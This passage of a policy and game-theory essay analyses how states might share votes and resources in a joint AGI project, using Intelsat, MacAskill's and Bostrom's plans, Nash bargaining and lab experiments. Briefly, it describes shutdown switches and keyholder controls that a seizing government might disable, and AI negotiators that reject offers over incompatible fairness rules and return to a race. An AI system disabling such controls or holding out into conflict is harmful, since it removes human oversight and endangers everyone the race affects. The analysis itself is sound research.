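| Compute received since 2022 | 88% | 12% |
| Compute owned by its companies, end of 2025 | 93% | 7% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 96% | 4% |
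| Spending on AI infrastructure, 2025 | 75% | 25% |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | 88% | 12% |

China's share ranges from 4% to 25%, and both extremes come from money spent in a single year.

Counting the supply of chips as a contribution would give shares to countries that own little compute. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. American companies have 85% of the market for chip design and Chinese companies have 5%. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) identifies chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of compute, which is a good reason to count chip supply. A partner that contributes only money may be unable to buy chips with it.

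But it is hard to put a value on an indispensable supplier. Suppose a project needs American designs, Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and would be worthless if any one were missing. Each of the three suppliers can then claim 100% of the project's value, and the claims add up to 300%. One solution is to give each party its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds when it joins the project, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Here the last party to join adds all the value, and each party is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third. Shares based on what each supplier charges for its product would be quite different.

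Ranking countries by talent changes the order again. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so a rule that credited the country of education could give China a majority. Abecassis and colleagues, who want middle powers to build their own AI together, instead count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, including people who were born in France, say, and work in California. They think a joint project could "call home" many of these researchers, but governments can't pledge researchers the way they pledge money, because researchers are free to refuse.

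### Intelsat

The best-documented precedent for votes of this kind is Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Members invested capital, earned a return on it, and paid for the service they used.

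The United States could have built a satellite system alone. It led in the technology, and COMSAT, a company Congress had created for the purpose, had already ordered the first satellite. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on other countries would have undermined that. It also needed those countries to build or allow ground stations. The Europeans considered threatening to launch a rival system, realised that their technology was not good enough, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

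Each country's votes depended on its use of the system. Before the first launch there was no use to measure, so the founders estimated it from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by adding calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes.

New members would dilute that share, since the founders gave up votes in proportion to make room for them. To limit the dilution, the agreements capped newcomers' combined votes at 17% and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, so it could never lose an ordinary vote.

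Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Those three countries could then supply exactly enough votes, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

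The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, when the network achieved global coverage, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the United States used. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. A new assembly gave each country one vote, while another body still weighted votes by use.

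The revision shows that a leading power can accept a smaller share later in return for a fast deal now. It is weaker evidence about AI because the stakes were lower. The United States lost some control over a telephone and television network, and militaries ran separate systems. But Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, which should get them better terms.

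### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill adapted this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The proposal has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Taiwan is not a founder because leaving it out would make it easier for China to join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

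MacAskill divides the equity as follows:

| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to later members, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of the 10% is split equally among these countries, and the other half is split by population. Votes follow equity, but companies and individuals that buy shares receive only profits, not votes.

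The American share is lower than any of the compute figures would justify. The founders invest in proportion to the equity they receive, so the shares determine the payments and aren't based on measured contributions. MacAskill says he chose an American majority because it is feasible. He argues that the United States dominates economically and politically, especially in AI, and that the most likely alternative to an international project is one dominated by the United States. Although the shares are presented as equity, his argument for the majority is based on what the United States would have without a deal.

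Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would also have physical safeguards. Half the computing capacity would be outside the United States, all the founders' leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and no one could decrypt the finished model without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

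MacAskill presents the plan as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong. Like the Intelsat founders, the members would negotiate a permanent arrangement later, within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

### Votes and influence

The Banzhaf index measures a bloc's influence by how often it is decisive. A bloc is decisive in a winning combination of yes votes if the proposal would fail without it. Each bloc's share of the influence is the number of winning combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these counts for all blocs.

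Suppose all the equity in MacAskill's plan carries votes, and the United States (52%), the other founders (15%), and everyone else (33%) each vote as a bloc. Under a simple majority, the United States can win alone and no combination can win without it. The other two blocs are never decisive, so the United States has 100% of the influence on the index and they have none.

Under a two-thirds rule, the possible coalitions are:

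| Voting yes | Votes | Result | Decisive blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | Fails | None |
| United States and other founders | 67 | Passes | Both |
| United States and everyone else | 85 | Passes | Both |
| Other founders and everyone else | 48 | Fails | None |
| All three | 100 | Passes | United States |

The United States is decisive three times and each of the other two blocs once, so the United States has 60% of the influence and the others have 20% each. The bloc with 33% of the votes has no more influence than the one with 15%, because either can give the United States the votes it lacks.

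Under this rule, the other founders would lose all their influence by giving up one percentage point of equity. If they had 14% and everyone else had 34%, the founders and the United States would together have 66%, just short of two-thirds. The founders would never be decisive, so influence would be split equally between the United States and everyone else.

Shares without votes have a larger effect. If companies and individuals buy all of the 23% that is for sale, only 77% of the equity carries votes, and the United States has 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5%. If major decisions require two-thirds of the votes that members hold, the United States could pass them alone. It could also do so at the start, before any of the 23% is sold.

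The separate requirement for founders' consent would then be the only check in the voting rules. Six of the nine founders must agree, so the United States would need five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the founders' consent. This may be an oversight in an unfinished draft, but if a real treaty repeated it, the allies could lose the say in major decisions that the rule was meant to give them.

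Early Intelsat was similar. Suppose Europe is treated as one bloc, with the 31.4% of the votes that the other founders did not hold, and Canada, Australia and Japan as another, with 8.5%. On an important decision that needed 12.5% beyond the American votes, the United States and Europe each had 50% of the influence and the other three had none. When the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, the United States had 60% and each bloc had 20%, as in MacAskill's plan.

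The effect of the 40% cap would have depended heavily on how the other members voted. Under simple majority voting, a member with 40% has no influence if the other 60% always vote together. If the others split into three blocs of 20%, that member has half the influence and each bloc has a sixth.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but in practice some alliances are more likely than others. If the other founders nearly always sided with the United States, they would rarely use their power to block it, and the 33% held by everyone else would count for much less than the index suggests. The calculation is better for finding a bloc whose votes can never change the outcome than for predicting who will get their way.

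### Buying shares on the open market

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people, funds and governments around the world be able to buy stock in them. Only money would count as a contribution, and the share price on the date of purchase would determine how large a stake it bought. Governments would not have to negotiate a table of shares, because the market would largely set them. They would still regulate the companies, and the host government would promise not to seize them.

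The company's charter would still have to convert shares into votes. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of stock, which all pay profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose 90% of the shares are in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third. Every 100 shares then carry 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes, and the one share in the third class has 85% of them. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but suggests that key parties could receive the 1,000-vote shares as founders' shares. The company might also cap any one country at, say, 20%. That cap would let China hold twice its share of recent compute, if it could afford the stock and the United States agreed to sell.

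One objection is that rich people and countries would buy most of the influence. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little, but compares this with what he sees as the realistic alternative, a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Ownership of the world's stocks scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Governments and charities could also buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and taxes would spread some of the profits.

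The comparison is fair for profits but less fair for control. If a few holders have shares with 1,000 votes each, votes will be far more concentrated than stock. The comparison is also with a purely national project, and MacAskill's plan, which gives 5% of the equity to countries by population, would be a harder test.

Rival states might buy shares and keep racing. Bostrom agrees that a stake in an American company would not make a rival give up its own programme today, partly because the United States might refuse to export the most capable systems. But a rival would have even more reason to race against a project in which it had no stake. Bostrom thinks that shares might make the race less urgent, and could be enough to persuade a rival not to race if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

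Shareholders also have to trust the host country not to seize the company once it becomes immensely valuable. Bostrom's main answer is that wide ownership would give influential people in many countries, including the host, a personal reason to defend property rights. The company could also place data centres abroad, and a group of countries could hold keys to the American ones, which would stop running if too many keyholders withheld their signals. However, a government ready to seize the company might disable this shutdown mechanism first.

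Bostrom concedes that an intergovernmental project could be more attractive to other countries for two reasons. It might seem a more legitimate way to bring in a new era than a company based in a foreign country. Also, the country where a company is incorporated collects most of the tax on its profits by default. At a 21% tax rate, a foreign government with 20% of the shares would get 15.8% of the pre-tax profits, while the host would get 21% without owning any shares. Bostrom suggests that the United States could offer foreign investors a tax concession, but thinks investors would be more likely to get favourable treatment under a treaty.

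## Shares set by a threat point in Nash bargaining

The odds of winning a race determine the least that each party should accept, but not how to divide the surplus. In the linear example with 70/30 odds and a 20% risk of ruin, the first party's share could be anywhere from 56 to 76 units. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that picks one point in such a range. The rule uses only the set of outcomes the parties could reach together and their disagreement point, or threat point.

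### Nash's axioms

Nash did not start from a view about who deserves what. He listed four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all:

- Efficiency: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the attainable utilities and the disagreement point look the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of a party's utility does not change the outcome.
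- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose some outcome from a large set, they still choose it when other outcomes drop out of the set.

Write d1 and d2 for the parties' utilities at the disagreement point. Among the outcomes that leave neither party worse off than that, the rule selects the one that maximises

(U1 − d1)(U2 − d2)

To prove this, we can rescale both utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No attainable pair of utilities can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally gave such a pair would have a product above 1. So every attainable outcome that leaves neither party worse off than disagreement lies in the triangle of non-negative pairs that add up to 2 or less. If the whole triangle were available, efficiency and symmetry would require (1,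 1). By the fourth axiom, removing the unattainable parts of the triangle does not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

The lottery step works only if the attainable set is convex, which it is when the parties can randomize between outcomes.

With linear utility, maximising the product means splitting the surplus equally. In the example with a 20% risk of ruin, each party gets its minimum plus half of the 20 spare units, so the split is 66/34. A greater risk of ruin makes the split more even, because the first party's advantage is worth less when the race is more likely to destroy the prize. At a 50% risk, the split is 60/40.

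### The race at odds of 90/10

The parties no longer split the surplus equally in units when their utility is curved. In the Forethought race for 10,000 units, where utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, odds of 90/10 give the United States an expected utility of 3.6 and China 0.4. If x is the number of units that go to the United States, the Nash solution maximises

(log x − 3.6)(log(10,000 − x) − 0.4)

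The maximum is at about 8,847 units for the United States and 1,153 for China. The table compares this with three other rules.

| Rule | United States | China | US utility gain | China's utility gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the odds | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.354 | 2.600 | 0.921 |
| Nash solution | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0.347 | 2.662 | 0.923 |
| Equal split of the surplus units | 69.9% | 30.1% | 0.244 | 3.079 | 0.753 |
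| Even split of everything | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.099 | 3.299 | 0.326 |

Both sides prefer all four outcomes, including the even split, to racing. The choice of rule moves China's share from 10% to 50%, although the balance of power stays the same.

The Nash solution is so far from 70/30 because China has more reason than the United States to give way at that split. Suppose the United States demands another 100 units. These would increase its gain over the disagreement point by about 2.5%, so it would accept up to a 2.5% risk that the talks collapse. China would lose only about 0.5% of its much larger gain, so it would accept at most a 0.5% risk to resist. China continues to have more reason to give way until the split reaches 88/12, where another 100 units would be worth 1.4% of each side's gain.

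The result is close to the odds because a party with logarithmic utility loses little by sharing a very large prize. Even a tenth of the 10,000 units has a utility of 3, compared with 4 for all of them. If sharing did not reduce utility, a deal would give each side 4. The United States would gain 0.4, because it had a 10% chance of losing without a deal, and China would gain 3.6, because it had a 90% chance. With logarithmic utility, the Nash shares are inversely proportional to the gains, so they would be exactly 90/10. The approximation improves as the prize grows, and with a million units at stake the solution is 89/11. With the original 10,000 units and odds of 70/30, it is about 69/31. On these assumptions, negotiators could come close to the Nash solution by setting weights equal to the odds of winning.

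The match no longer holds when the two sides have different attitudes to risk. In the earlier example with even odds, linear utility for the United States and logarithmic utility for China, the Nash solution gives the United States about 8,620 units, well above the 7,450 it would get from an equal split of the surplus. China's risk aversion reduces its share both by lowering the minimum it would accept and by making it willing to settle for a small part of the surplus.

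### From the solution to a weight

The Nash solution implies that each party's weight in a merged AI is proportional to

1 / (its gain over the disagreement point)

Near the solution, a small change increases the product only if it raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Weighting each party's utility by 1 divided by its gain at the solution converts changes in utility into percentage changes in gain, so the weighted sum has its maximum at the same outcome as the product. At 90/10, the gains are 0.347 and 2.662, and the weights are 2.88 and 0.38. Scaled to add up to 100, the weights are 88.5 and 11.5, which equal the shares because utility is logarithmic.

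These weights also adjust to the scale of each party's utility. If China's negotiators multiply its utility by ten, its weight falls to a tenth of what it was, so the merged AI makes the same choices.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers putting all utilities on a common scale and adding them up instead. A standard method of normalising, such as giving every utility function the same variance, ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave a party worse off than it would have been with no compromise. A party that could foresee this would refuse to join. The Nash solution never leaves a party worse off in this way. The paper is about parties in distant parts of the universe that cannot communicate, but the objection to adding normalised utilities applies to any merger.

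With linear utility, the implied weights don't determine a split. In the 66/34 split above, both parties gain exactly 10 units, so their weights are equal and every split gives the same weighted total. The parties would have to write the shares into the agreement or draw lots for the weights. For Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, which cannot share the universe at all, the Nash solution sets the odds of the draw. If one would win a war 56% of the time, the other would win 24% of the time, and war would otherwise ruin both, the lottery should give them chances of 66% and 34%.

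An AI built to maximise the product directly, with no weights, would prefer a coin toss between paperclips and staples to either result, and once the coin had landed it would want to toss again. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds more generally that the Nash solution is inconsistent with the paper's definition of rationality for a group's preferences. The parties can avoid this by using the product once, during the talks, to set the weights, and then building an AI with those weights.

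### Exponents, and counting power twice

Nash's symmetry axiom rules out any advantage that does not appear in the utilities or the disagreement point. In 1977 the economist Ehud Kalai studied what happens without it. The parties then maximise

(U1 − d1)^a (U2 − d2)^(1 − a)

where the exponent a is between 0 and 1. With linear utility, the first party receives a fraction a of the surplus, and a = 0.5 gives Nash's original solution.

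A bargaining model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 gives one interpretation of the exponents. Two parties take turns making offers, and every round of delay makes an agreement worth less to them. If the first party discounts the future at a rate r1 and the second at r2, and the time between offers is very short, the first party's exponent is r2/(r1 + r2). A party with a discount rate of 5% a year that faces one with a rate of 10% gets an exponent of two thirds. The more patient party gets the larger exponent because it loses less by turning down an offer. When both are equally patient, the result is Nash's solution. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* call this a "remarkable coincidence", since Rubinstein's theory models offers and refusals while Nash's starts from abstract axioms.

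Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that fear of a breakdown can have the same effect as impatience. In their model, the talks may collapse at any moment for reasons outside the parties' control. The party that thinks collapse is less likely behaves like a more patient one and gets the larger exponent.

Power can therefore enter through the disagreement point or the exponents. The next table shows three ways of applying the same 90/10 advantage to the Forethought race. In the second row, the exponents are 0.9 and 0.1, and a breakdown would leave each side with one unit, so neither has the better threat.

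| Where the advantage enters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point only | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| Exponents only | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Both | 97.8% | 2.2% |

Either method alone gives about 88/12. Using both methods counts the American lead twice and cuts China's share by about four fifths. A negotiator could easily make this mistake in good faith by calculating each side's prospects in a race and then adding "bargaining power" for better models, even though the better models are the reason for those prospects. Unequal exponents make sense only for an advantage that would remain if the odds in the race were even, such as a rival's need to sign before an election.

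*Endogenous bargaining power*, by Esteban and Sákovics, offers a respectable argument for letting power affect the surplus as well. It treats an agreement as the limit of a series of partial agreements, each of which reflects the parties' relative power at that stage. Suppose the parties in the linear race first guarantee each other their minimums of 56 and 24. That leaves 20 units, and if they could fight over those at the same odds and the same risk of ruin, their new minimums would be 11.2 and 4.8 of the 20. That leaves 4 units to divide in the same way, and so on. The totals approach 70 and 30, in line with the odds, instead of Nash's 66 and 34. The argument depends on the parties being able to fight over the remainder separately. Racers who risk a shared catastrophe probably can't, because ruin would destroy the guaranteed units too.

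### What would happen without a deal

Nash's formula takes the disagreement point as given. In an AI race, it is often unclear which outcome that should be.

In Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's two models, the threat of a race affects the shares differently. If the parties hurry because the talks might collapse, the disagreement point is the outcome of a collapse. This model fits a race that continues during the negotiations, since either side might win before they finish. In the other model, the parties hurry only because delay postpones the benefits of AI. That model fits a case where both sides have paused and neither will restart unless it chooses to. The option of leaving to race then sets the minimum each party will accept. It has no effect on a party already getting more than that, because a threat to leave a better deal for a worse race is not credible.

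At odds of 90/10, the United States gets 88% of the resources if the race is the disagreement point, but only half if the race is a floor and the parties are equally patient, because half is more than the 40% it could secure by racing. At odds of 95/5, its floor rises to 63%, and it gets that share. A weaker party therefore has a strong reason, apart from safety, to want a pause during the talks, and a stronger party has a matching reason to keep racing while it negotiates.

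The parties might also fail to agree today but sign next year. In the earlier example of delay at odds of 80/20, the United States valued the prospect of a deal in a year at 6,503 units and China valued it at 2,981. If that later deal is the real alternative to signing now, only 516 units of surplus remain to be divided. Splitting these equally gives the United States a total of about 6,761 units, compared with 5,789 when the race is the fallback. Parties can also deliberately change the disagreement point by making a breakdown worse for the other side.

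With three or more parties, some may be able to make a smaller deal without the others. Suppose three laboratories could produce 99 units together and nothing alone. The three-party Nash solution gives each 33. But if two of them could produce 90 units without the third, they would do better to leave and take 45 each. Treutlein shows that such instability can occur under the Nash solution, so calculating each party's threat point separately is not enough.

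The voting rule also affects each party's share. Economists found, in work summarised by the University of Nottingham, that when agreement must be unanimous, a party with a better disagreement value gets more in equilibrium. When a majority is enough, a very good disagreement value can hurt a party, because the others can keep more for themselves by forming a majority without it. A country that could do well alone would want a veto in the founding talks, because without one, a coalition of weaker countries might exclude it.

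### A rival solution

The axiom about irrelevant alternatives has always been the most controversial of the four. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 that it allows a party to lose when its opportunities improve. Suppose two laboratories each measure utility from 0, for no deal, to 100. They can choose the first laboratory's favourite plan, worth 100 to the first and 0 to the second, the second's favourite, worth 0 to the first and 100 to the second, or a compromise worth 75 to each. The Nash solution is the compromise. Researchers then find a plan worth 100 to the first laboratory and 70 to the second. By mixing this plan with the second laboratory's favourite, the parties can now give the second laboratory at least as much as before for any utility the first one gets. Yet the Nash solution switches to the new plan, and the second laboratory's utility drops from 75 to 70.

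Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the axiom with one that prevents this. Their solution gives both parties the same fraction of their ideal gains, where a party's ideal gain is the most it could gain if the other received only its disagreement utility. In the example, the second laboratory would rise from 75 to about 77.

In the race at 90/10, the United States could get at most 9,997 units without China rejecting the deal, and China could get at most 6,019 without the United States rejecting it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each country 82% of its ideal gain in utility, or 84.9% of the resources for the United States and 15.1% for China. It also requires a convex set of outcomes, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* finds that it is no more consistent with group rationality than Nash's solution.

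An AI could competently follow either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which is why Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* treats the choice between them as a source of danger. Suppose the American system will not accept less than its share under the Nash solution, and the Chinese system will not accept less than its share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They demand 88.5% and 15.1% of the resources, a total of 103.6%. Because these demands exceed what is available by 3.6 percentage points, the two systems would return to a race that the United States values at 40% of the resources and China at less than 0.1%.

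Even a sensible system might refuse to give up a few points to avoid conflict if it is committed to rejecting offers it considers unfair. It may have such a commitment because a system that accepts anything is easy to exploit. The commitment could develop in training against other agents, or from imitating people who have it. Better reasoning might not remove the conflict either. To agree on a solution, the two systems would have to choose between rules that favour different sides. That is another bargaining problem, and they might disagree about how to settle it too.

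The Center on Long-Term Risk's article suggests that developers should deal with this before their systems do. They could train compatible systems or build a single joint one, which would leave no separate AIs to bargain. The developers would still have to agree on terms, but the article argues that this would be easier for them than for their successors because they know less about which rule would benefit them. That ignorance helps when two developers are evenly matched. It helps much less with power-tracking weights, since a party that knows it is ahead can repeat the calculations above and see that Nash's solution suits it better. The article also expects trouble in close races, where both sides may fix their systems' bargaining habits before either sees what the other has done.

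Treutlein regards the Nash solution as a possible Schelling point, an answer that parties might converge on without communicating because each expects the other to think of it. Experiments show that the even split is a better candidate among people.

### Do people divide as threat points predict?

In *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, Hoffman and Spitzer (1985) describe a test they first ran in a 1982 study. Two people met face to face, and a coin toss made one of them the controller. The controller could take $12 and leave the other with nothing, or the two could agree on how to divide $14. The Nash solution splits the $2 surplus equally, so the controller should get $13 and the other person $1. According to *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991), all 12 pairs split the $14 evenly, which left each controller with $5 less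 than they could have taken without an agreement.

Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that people did not feel entitled to an advantage they owed to a coin. In 1985 they had some pairs play a simple game for the controller's position, and in some sessions the instructions said that the winner had earned it. McAdams (1998), a review of experiments in law and economics, gives the proportion of nearly even splits:

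| How the controller got the position | Nearly even splits |
|---|---|
| Coin toss or game, with no statement about earning it | 61% |
| Coin toss, with the statement | 50% |
| Game, with the statement | 32% |

The statement made more difference than the game. Accounts of the last group disagree on how far the controllers used their position. Hoffman and colleagues report that only 4 of 22 pairs split evenly and that controllers took $12.52 on average. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports that the average was still below what controllers could have taken alone. The $12.52 cannot come from the same bargains as McAdams's 32%, because if 32% of pairs had split nearly evenly, the other controllers would have had to take more than the whole $14 on average. All three accounts nevertheless show that many people with an earned advantage gave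 part of it away.

Larger gains from a deal may weaken this generosity. McAdams describes a similar experiment by Harrison and McKee, in which generous divisions fell from 9 of 15 to 1 of 9 when the surplus rose from $1 to $2. Both the groups and the sums were small. Some controllers in the experiment had previously bargained under a rule that required both sides to agree, and 13 of these 17 got at least as much as they could have taken alone.

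These designs had only one or two possible threat points. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, varied each person's disagreement payoff at random between 5% and 45% of the total, and both people knew both payoffs. In theory, if one person's disagreement payoff rises by £1, that person's share should rise by 50p and the other person's should fall by 50p.

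People responded about half as much as that. In one version, the two bargainers each made a single demand at the same time, and got only their disagreement payoffs if the demands added up to more than the amount available. An extra £1 of disagreement payoff was then worth about 20p. When they could exchange offers freely until time ran out, it was worth about 30p. Risk aversion cannot explain the weak response, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can.

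In the 2017 experiment, 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen earned their disagreement payoffs. They spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15p a string, and then bargained over £10. Some had longer strings than others, so in about a quarter of the pairs one person earned more than £5 and would lose money by splitting evenly. Pairs divided the money roughly as theory predicts only when one person had earned more than £5 and the two could exchange offers freely. In the other conditions, people still responded too little to their disagreement payoffs.

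The norm of an even split seems to restrain people's demands until one of them would lose money by following it. In the Forethought race, the stronger side would lose from an even split once its chance of winning passes about 92%. At 90/10, an equal division of the surplus would give a 70/30 split. If negotiators responded to their threat points only 40% to 60% as much as theory predicts, as Anbarci and Feltovich's participants did in 2013, the split would be between 58/42 and 62/38. With linear utility, an even split always leaves the likely winner worse off than racing unless the race carries a serious risk of ruin, so the norm would have less influence.

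### AI agents and states

AI systems might negotiate a merger on behalf of governments or companies, so their bargaining habits matter too. Three experiments from 2026 have language models bargain with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has models negotiate supply contracts with private information and compares them with a rational negotiator who closes a deal within two rounds whenever both sides can gain. More capable models capture more of the available surplus and more reliably avoid contracts that leave them worse off than no deal. Nash's theory assumes that bargainers never accept such contracts.

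*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) finds that even the strongest agents miss some of the gains from trade. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. AI agents that concealed their principals' threat points would face the same limit, however intelligent they were.

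The experiment closest to an unequal partnership is *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Hold-up occurs when one party makes an investment it cannot recover and the other uses this to demand better terms. As its title states, contractual options did not prevent hold-up when the agents could renegotiate them. A laboratory that moved its chips into a joint project before settling its weight would be exposed in the same way. The two experiments with private information are weaker evidence of how AI agents divide a surplus when their positions are unequal and known to both. A direct test would give AI agents Anbarci and Feltovich's task and measure whether an extra £1 of disagreement payoff brings an agent 50p, or the 20p to 30p it brought the students.

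Generalising from students to states is risky. A student who gives up $5 is giving away their own money, whereas a government that gave up a third of the resources in space would have to explain this to its voters. Being watched may also make people more generous but governments less so. Hoffman and colleagues had people divide $10 with a stranger who had no say, under a procedure that hid each person's choice even from the experimenters. About two thirds gave nothing, far more than in their other treatments, which suggests that much of the generosity in other experiments comes from a wish to look fair. Governments are watched too, but their citizens are more likely to punish them for conceding too much than for taking too much.

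What people consider a fair offer also varies between societies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's article cites a study in which one person proposed a division and the other could only accept it or leave both with nothing. Average offers were usually between 42% and 48% among Western students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Two delegations could therefore each sincerely find the other's opening offer insulting.

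Nash's theory assumes that both sides know the threat point. In the laboratory, it is a sum of money they can read on a screen, but in a race each side has to estimate it. McAdams describes an experiment in which Loewenstein and colleagues gave students 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case and asked them to negotiate a settlement. If they failed, a judge's award would apply, which they had to predict. The actual award was $30,560. Although all the students had read the same pages, those playing the plaintiff predicted an award $14,527 higher on average than those playing the defendant. In a follow-up, 94% of pairs settled when they learned their roles after reading the testimony, compared with 72% when they learned them beforehand.

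Fearon argued that rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds of winning. These students had the same information, but having a side was enough to make them disagree. The United States and China already know which side they are on when they read the evidence. They could still agree on a formula and a method of estimating the odds before the next round of model evaluations, while neither knows whom the results will favour.

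## How parties raise their share before signing

If the parties agree early on a formula that rewards power, each has a reason to acquire more of whatever the formula counts before signing. Until they sign, racing raises a party's share, even though the deal is meant to end the race.

### A costly contest without a fight

Suppose two parties will divide a prize worth V. Each first spends money on power, x for the first party and y for the second, and the agreement then gives the first party the fraction x/(x + y). This is the ratio form from the economics of contests, used here to set shares instead of odds. After its costs, the first party is left with

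V · x/(x + y) − x

Suppose two parties spend x and y to compete for a prize worth V, which is divided in proportion to their spending. One more unit of spending adds Vy/(x + y)² to the first party's part of the prize, so it keeps spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of that unit. The second party does the same, so in equilibrium x = y. The condition then becomes V/(4x) = 1, and each party spends V/4.

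When the prize V is 100, each party spends 25, receives 50 and keeps 25. Together they spend half the prize to reach the same 50/50 split they would have had if neither had spent anything. But a party that cut its spending alone would be worse off. If it went from 25 to 10, it would save 15 but lose about 21, because its share would fall from 50 to about 29.

If utility is linear, the parties would spend as much under an agreement that divides the prize by their odds of winning as they would in a real race for the whole prize, because an even chance of 100 units is worth the same to each party as a certain 50. Such an agreement can spare them the risk of ruin at the end of the race, but not the spending that leads up to it.

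If power decides only a fraction k of the prize and the parties split the rest evenly, an extra unit of spending brings in only k times as much, so each party spends kV/4.

| Part of the prize that power decides | Each spends | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (k = 1) | 25 | 25 |
| Half (k = 0.5) | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| None (k = 0) | 0 | 50 |

Unequal parties waste nearly as much as equal ones. If the first party pays half as much as the second for the same power, it gets two thirds of the prize at k = 1, and each still spends about 22. Adding parties increases the waste. Five equal companies would spend 16 each, or 80 in total.

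### Which bargaining rules encourage arming

Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, models bargaining in contests like this and shows that the choice of division rule has real economic effects. The fullest comparison of rules is *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* by Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002). In their model, two parties claim the same land, and each divides its workforce between making guns and producing goods. Making guns raises a party's chance of winning a fight, and so its threat payoff, but leaves fewer workers to produce goods. The parties divide the land instead of fighting because extra land brings diminishing returns, which have the same effect as risk aversion. They know in advance which division rule they will use.

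The split-the-surplus rule gives both parties the same gain in utility over the threat point. The equal sacrifice rule leaves both parties the same amount short of their ideal payoffs (the most each could get without the other refusing). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lies between the two.

When the parties are identical, each gets half the land under all three rules. But they make the most guns under split-the-surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so both are best off under equal sacrifice. Under split-the-surplus, a gun shrinks the surplus both parties share but strengthens only its owner's claim. Under equal sacrifice, a gun directly reduces its owner's ideal payoff and helps the owner only by reducing the rival's.

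The Forethought race shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose the odds start even and the United States raises its chance of winning to 55%.

| Rule | US share at 50% | US share at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 50% | 50.2% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50% | 53.6% |
| Nash | 50% | 54.7% |
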